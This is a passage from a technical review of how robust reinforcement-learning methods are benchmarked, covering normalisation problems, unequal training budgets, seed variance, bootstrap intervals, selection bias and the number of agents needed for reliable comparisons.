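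According to the paper's abstract, smoothing observations over time "consistently achieves strong performance". That is broadly true on LunarLander, where a moving average raised SAC's score from 0.590 to 0.752 under PGD, a ten-step attack. On Highway, smoothing nearly halved SAC's score under all three attacks, so someone who added it because of the abstract could make a sound agent much worse.

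The PPO rows are less informative. On LunarLander, PPO had learned the task badly, and dividing by its low return inflates every change. Mohan and colleagues rightly do not treat its scores above 1 as evidence of robustness. On Highway, its score is exactly 1.000 under every attack and filter. An agent whose results never change may hardly be using its observations, in which case attacking those observations does not test its robustness.

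The badly trained agent can also reverse a ranking. Averaged over all six rows, outlier clipping scores −2.60 and the attack detector −2.04, so the detector looks better. Without the row for PPO on LunarLander, the averages are 0.20 and −0.10, so clipping looks better. Neither filter is worth using on these results, but the reversal shows why benchmark designers should check that agents have learned the task before normalising by their returns.

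### Training budgets, adapted methods and tuning to the suite

Methods run on the same tests can still differ in how much training they get. Chen and colleagues trained SAC-based methods for 1 million steps and most PPO-based ones for 2 million, reasoning that PPO learns less from each step. On Walker2d, the PPO run still took less time, 0.8 hours against 1.6 for SAC. ATLA and ATLA-SA kept their original training length of about 5 million steps, 2.5 times as many as the plain PPO agent they are compared with.

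The researchers defend the choice by noting that the 2021 ATLA paper used the same pair of budgets. But they also justify PPO's second million steps by showing that PPO was still making useful progress. If PPO would have kept improving after 2 million steps, part of the 5.5-point gain in the first row of the gains table comes from longer training. Training a plain PPO agent for 5 million steps would settle this. Training length also differs among the offline methods, and RORL trains for three times as many updates as IQL on some tasks. RFQI's results come from its best saved agent, while the other methods' results come from their last.

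Fitting many methods into one library also means changing some of them. ATLA normally trains its adversary by trial and error in the simulator, which an offline method doesn't have, so the offline version uses the critic's gradient instead. The library's version of RAMU runs on PPO, although the original was designed for a different type of algorithm. RAMBO's adversary has a weight of zero on Walker2d, so RAMBO's score there doesn't measure the effect of adversarial training. A poor result for an adapted method is weak evidence against the original until someone confirms that the new code reproduces the original paper's scores.

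Settings affect results as much as code does. On the MuJoCo tasks, DR-SAC trained with gravity, body shape and motor strength varied by up to 10 per cent from normal, while the tests varied them by up to 40 per cent. Training on a wider range might have improved results at the severe levels, or it might have made learning harder, as it did on HalfCheetah in 2020. DR-SAC also had an advantage because the tests varied the same three properties as its training.

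That advantage will grow once researchers design methods with the suite in mind. Anyone can now read the list of 220 settings, widen the randomisation to match and report a higher score without making agents more robust to anything else. In RRLS, domain randomisation and M2TD3 already train on the ranges that the test grid covers. A suite could test submitted agents on physical properties it hasn't published, or hold out one type of disturbance at a time, so that every method also faces conditions its designers couldn't prepare for.

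## Random seeds and the uncertainty of a reported gap

Even when every method gets the same tasks, disturbances and training steps, chance can decide how two methods rank. A training seed fixes the random numbers behind an agent's starting weights and exploratory actions, and agents that differ only in their seed can get very different returns. Two re-analyses of ordinary reinforcement learning measured how badly this can mislead a comparison. Comparisons of robust methods involve more randomness, because the attackers used to grade an agent also start from random seeds.

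### One algorithm that looked like two

*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test across the whole of training gave p = 0.0016. Taken literally, that means chance would produce such a difference about once in 600 tries. The p-value was probably too low, since neighbouring points on a learning curve are correlated and shouldn't count as separate evidence. Even so, a reader who saw the two curves labelled as different methods would probably have concluded that one was better.

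*Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) describes the same effect for TRPO and DDPG. Papers at the time normally averaged five runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer.

Large gaps can also be uncertain. On Walker2d, the actor-critic algorithm ACKTR averaged 2,285 and DDPG averaged 1,582, a lead of 44 per cent. Henderson and colleagues calculated a 95 per cent interval of −81 to +112 per cent for that lead.

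### What 100 runs revealed about Atari 100k

Atari 100k is a benchmark of 26 games in which an agent gets only 100,000 steps of practice per game, or two to three hours of play. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, producing 13,000 agents. The original papers had used between 5 and 20 runs. The researchers repeatedly drew small sets of runs from their 100 to see how much a paper's headline score, the median over games, depended on which runs it included.

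Some published medians were far too high or too low. DER probably does better than OTR, although the published scores had put OTR ahead. The median also has a bias that depends on the number of runs. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with 5 runs differed from the one with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's lead of 0.08 over a rival. Even with 100 runs in each set, two separate sets of SPR runs could have medians that differed by 20 per cent.

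### Interquartile means, bootstrap intervals and the probability of improvement

Agarwal and colleagues recommend replacing the median with the interquartile mean. With $K$ scores sorted from lowest to highest, and $K$ divisible by four, it is

$$\text{IQM} = \frac{2}{K} \sum_{k=K/4+1}^{3K/4} x_{(k)}$$

They also suggest the probability of improvement, the chance that a randomly chosen run of method A beats a randomly chosen run of method B on the same task, averaged over tasks. The table shows both for invented returns of eight agents per method:

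| Method (invented) | Returns of eight agents | Mean | IQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000; 3,800; 4,000; 4,100; 4,200; 4,300; 4,400; 4,600 | 3,800 | 4,150 |
| B | 3,650; 3,750; 3,850; 3,950; 4,050; 4,150; 4,250; 4,350 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

A's agent scores higher in 40 of the 64 possible pairings, so the probability of improvement is 62.5 per cent. A also has the higher IQM, but B has the higher mean because one of A's agents failed. The IQM discards outliers, which makes sense when comparing typical performance with few runs. For a claim about robustness, however, the failed agent's score of 1,000 may be the most important result in the table.

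The effect of the IQM also depends on what each score represents. In the Atari analysis, each score was one trained agent's average over 100 episodes, so the IQM discarded whole runs. Andam and colleagues cite the same paper but apply the IQM to the episodes of an attack, so it discards individual episodes.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much a summary would change with new runs. For several tasks, the procedure is:

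1. Within each task, draw as many runs as the study has, at random, putting each one back before the next draw.
2. Calculate the summary, such as the IQM, from the drawn runs.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results.

With 26 games, bootstrapping gave accurate intervals from about ten runs, but the intervals were too narrow with three. Suppose three agents trained on one task earn 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three runs with replacement, and one of them picks the lowest agent three times. That is 3.7 per cent of draws, more than the 2.5 per cent that the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from 3,000 to 5,000, the range of the data. It misses the true mean whenever all three agents fall on the same side of it, which happens a quarter of the time if returns are spread symmetrically.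 The 95 per cent interval therefore contains the true mean only 75 per cent of the time.

These tools also changed the conclusions on other benchmarks. On six robot-control tasks, most algorithms didn't consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat. On ProcGen, UCB-DrAC, a method that alters the game images, had only a 40 to 50 per cent chance of beating PLR, which it was reported to improve on.

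### Four sources of variation in a robustness score

An attacked return depends on the agent's training seed, the attacker's settings, the attacker's training seed and the test episodes. For a worst-case claim, researchers treat the settings differently from the other three factors and search over them for the most harmful attack, because averaging over them would measure the average harm instead.

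Suppose a study trains $n$ agents, trains $k$ attackers with fixed settings against each one, and runs $m$ episodes per attacker. If the three remaining sources act independently, the variance of the overall average is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{J}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{agent}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{attacker}}}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{episode}}}{nkm}$$

Only $n$ appears in the first term. More episodes shrink the last term and leave the others unchanged, as in this example with standard deviations of 700 between agents, 200 between attackers and 700 between episodes:

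| Agents | Attackers per agent | Episodes per attacker | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 410 |
| 3 | 3 | 100,000 | 900,000 | 410 |
| 30 | 1 | 100 | 3,000 | 134 |

Using 100 times as many episodes does not visibly reduce the error, while using ten times as many agents cuts it by two thirds, even with a third of the original episodes.

In *GzDRL* (2026), five PPO runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves on a hovering task in the Gazebo robot simulator, while five runs with different seeds varied widely. Every agent faced the same 20 test episodes, so the variation must have come from training. Identical curves are useful for finding bugs, but five copies of a run give no more information about the algorithm than one.

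*Let's Play Again* (2019) studies how the scores of a single trained agent vary, and warns that choosing training seeds carefully doesn't make the reported scores reliable.

### Is Advis better than RADIAL on HalfCheetah?

On HalfCheetah, Advis had a lowest attacked return of 4,111.2 and RADIAL had 4,028.1, a gap of 83.1 points. The standard deviations over 1,000 episodes were 729 and 533. Treating both figures as ordinary means, the standard error of the gap is

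$$\sqrt{\frac{729^2}{1000} + \frac{533^2}{1000}} \approx 29$$

The gap is 2.9 standard errors, with a 95 per cent interval from about 27 to 139. If the same two agents were tested again against the same two attackers, Advis would probably still score higher. But somebody choosing between the methods will train a new agent, and this calculation doesn't include how much agents trained with the same method vary.

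Andam and colleagues trained every agent with three seeds. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains whether a row of the results table averages those three runs or describes a single agent. The example commands in the appendix attack one saved training run, and the researchers write in their companion paper that they report the agent that did best under attack. Both point to a single agent, in which case the published figures contain no information about the variation between seeds.

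The older PPO experiments give a rough idea of its size. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah for 2 million steps with the same size of network and report 2,201 ± 323, where 323 is the standard error over five seeds. The standard deviation between agents is therefore $323 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 722$. If Advis and RADIAL agents vary as much, the standard error of a gap between two averages of three agents is

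$$722 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{3}} \approx 590$$

This is about 20 times the figure from episodes alone. The 95 per cent interval then runs from roughly −1,550 to 1,720, so either method could be much better than the other.

The borrowed figure comes from older code and from tests without attacks, so the real variation could be much smaller. However, with three agents per method, the standard deviation between agents would have to be below about 37 points to distinguish an 83-point gap from zero. Advis also scored higher on HalfCheetah, by 119 points, in a second pair of agents trained with A3C as the base algorithm. This second comparison is more useful than another thousand episodes with the first pair, but if the methods were equally good, the same method would still score higher in both pairs half the time.

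The Hopper result is stronger. Advis led SA-PPO by 441 points, and PPO's returns varied far less between seeds on Hopper, with a standard deviation of about 139. With three agents per method, the standard error of the gap would be 113, and the gap is nearly four times that. The true standard error may be larger, because agents that earn similar returns without an attack can differ a lot under one.

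### The lowest attacker and the best agent

Reporting the lowest of 2,328 noisy returns biases a score downwards, while choosing the best of several agents biases it upwards. If $\hat{J}_k$ is the measured return under attacker $k$ and $\hat{M}_i$ is the measured robustness of agent $i$, with $J_k$ and $M_i$ their averages over repeated tests, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_k \hat{J}_k\Big] \le \min_k J_k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat{M}_i\Big] \ge \max_i M_i$$

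The size of the bias depends on how many candidates are nearly tied. The table gives the extreme case, in which all the attackers are equally strong and their measurement errors are independent and normally distributed:

| Equally strong attackers | 2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,328 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the lowest score, in standard errors | 0.56 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.5 |

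For Advis, one standard error is about 23 points, so its lowest score could be about 80 points too low, which is almost as much as its lead over RADIAL. By the same calculation, RADIAL's lowest score could be about 59 points too low. Yet that score was only 26 points below RADIAL's return without an attack. RADIAL's scores must have been less noisy than the formula assumes, perhaps because the IQM ignores the extreme episodes that inflate the standard deviation. The bias can therefore be about as large as the gap, but this calculation can't be used to correct the scores.

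The reported minimum may still be higher than the true worst case, since a stronger attacker could exist, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

The larger search for Advis could matter just as much, since it lists 135 combinations of training settings against 72 for RADIAL. If each combination produced one agent and the agents' scores differed only by chance, the best of 135 would on average score 0.22 standard deviations higher than the best of 72. With a standard deviation of 400 points, that is about 90 points, again more than the reported gap. This too is only a rough indication of scale, because early screening removed many candidates and some settings really are better than others.

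Selective reporting has reversed a published ranking. The paper that introduced CURL, one of the five Atari 100k algorithms, used a protocol that involved reporting a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated DER with the same protocol, DER scored far above the figure reported for CURL, and their 100 runs are strong evidence that DER is the better algorithm. Some researchers have also selected seeds. Henderson and colleagues found it was not uncommon for papers to report only the best few runs, and *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* mentions code that searches for the best seed.

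### Repeating the chosen test with fresh seeds

Researchers can remove both selection effects by using one set of results for choosing and another for reporting:

1. Use the existing agents and attackers to choose the training settings for each method and a short list of its most harmful attack settings.
2. Fix these choices and train new agents with seeds that played no part in them.
3. Train new attackers from the short list against each new agent, and use one set of episodes to find the strongest.
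4. Run that attacker on fresh episodes and report the result for every agent.

The trained attacker should stay the same between the last two steps. Its strength may come from a lucky training seed, but it is still a real attack on that agent, so only its score needs to be measured again.

This check trains 600 attackers per method and task (twenty attack settings with three seeds each, against ten new agents). That takes about 360 CPU-hours, compared with 1,382 for the original search. The short list of settings might miss stronger attacks, because Andam and colleagues didn't test whether strong attack settings carry over between seeds of the same defence. Repeating the full search on one or two of the new agents would show whether it had.

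### Paired tests and multiple comparisons

A paired test compares two methods under matched conditions and analyses the differences. It helps when the matched results rise and fall together:

$$\operatorname{Var}(a - b) = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2 \rho \, \sigma_a \sigma_b$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two results and $\rho$ is their correlation. If the standard deviations are equal and $\rho = 0.8$, pairing cuts the variance of the difference by 80 per cent. Two trained agents tested from the same starting positions may well have results this correlated, because some starting positions are harder for both.

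Giving two different algorithms the same training seed is less useful. They may begin with the same weights, but soon take different actions and learn from different experience. If their results are unrelated, pairing them by seed makes the test weaker. With three seeds per method, a paired test needs a gap of 4.3 standard errors to reach the 5 per cent level, compared with 2.8 for an unpaired test.

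A study with many comparisons can find some differences by chance. Comparing Advis with five rivals on three tasks gives 15 comparisons. If no real differences existed and the comparisons were independent, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one was significant at the 5 per cent level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0033 here. The HalfCheetah gap, with a p-value of about 0.0036, narrowly misses this threshold even when the test includes only variation between episodes and ignores variation between seeds.

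Whether significance tests need a correction for multiple comparisons depends on the claim. They need one if any significant win will be reported, but not if the claim is that a method beats every rival on every task, because that claim fails if any single comparison fails.

Henderson and colleagues call for significance testing, while Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals because a pass-or-fail threshold can lead readers to treat "not significant" as "no difference". With few seeds, the interval is more informative. The range of −1,550 to 1,720 shows that the HalfCheetah comparison is undecided, whereas readers could mistake a non-significant test result for evidence that Advis and RADIAL are equally good.

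### How many agents to train

Before an experiment, researchers can estimate how many agents they need. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap $\Delta$ at the 5 per cent level, each method needs about

$$n \approx 15.7 \left( \frac{\sigma}{\Delta} \right)^2$$

agents, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between agents. With the 722 points from the PPO experiments, the numbers are:

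| True gap in return | Agents per method |
|---|---|
| 83 | about 1,190 |
| 250 | about 130 |
| 500 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 9 |

The formula slightly underestimates how many agents are needed when that number is small. Training 1,190 agents per method to settle an 83-point gap is impractical, and a difference that small may not matter to users. A realistic plan starts with the smallest gap that would affect the choice of method.

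The estimate of $\sigma$ is itself uncertain, because five seeds determine a standard deviation only to within a factor of about 0.6 to 2.9. The true value behind the 722 could therefore lie anywhere from 430 to 2,070. Henderson and colleagues suggest raising all the returns from a small experiment by 25 per cent, drawing many bootstrap samples and counting how often a test detects the increase. If it rarely does, the experiment needs more runs. In a similar exercise on Atari 100k, it took 25 runs to detect a 25 per cent improvement in the median and 100 runs to detect a 10 per cent one. Detecting improvements in the IQM took fewer runs.

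These calculations concern average performance. A method can have a high average and still occasionally produce a fragile agent, and a small study will easily miss this. If three agents are all robust, the true failure rate could be as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With ten robust agents the upper limit is 26 per cent, and with 50, the number of policies Pinto and colleagues trained per task in 2017, it is 6 per cent.
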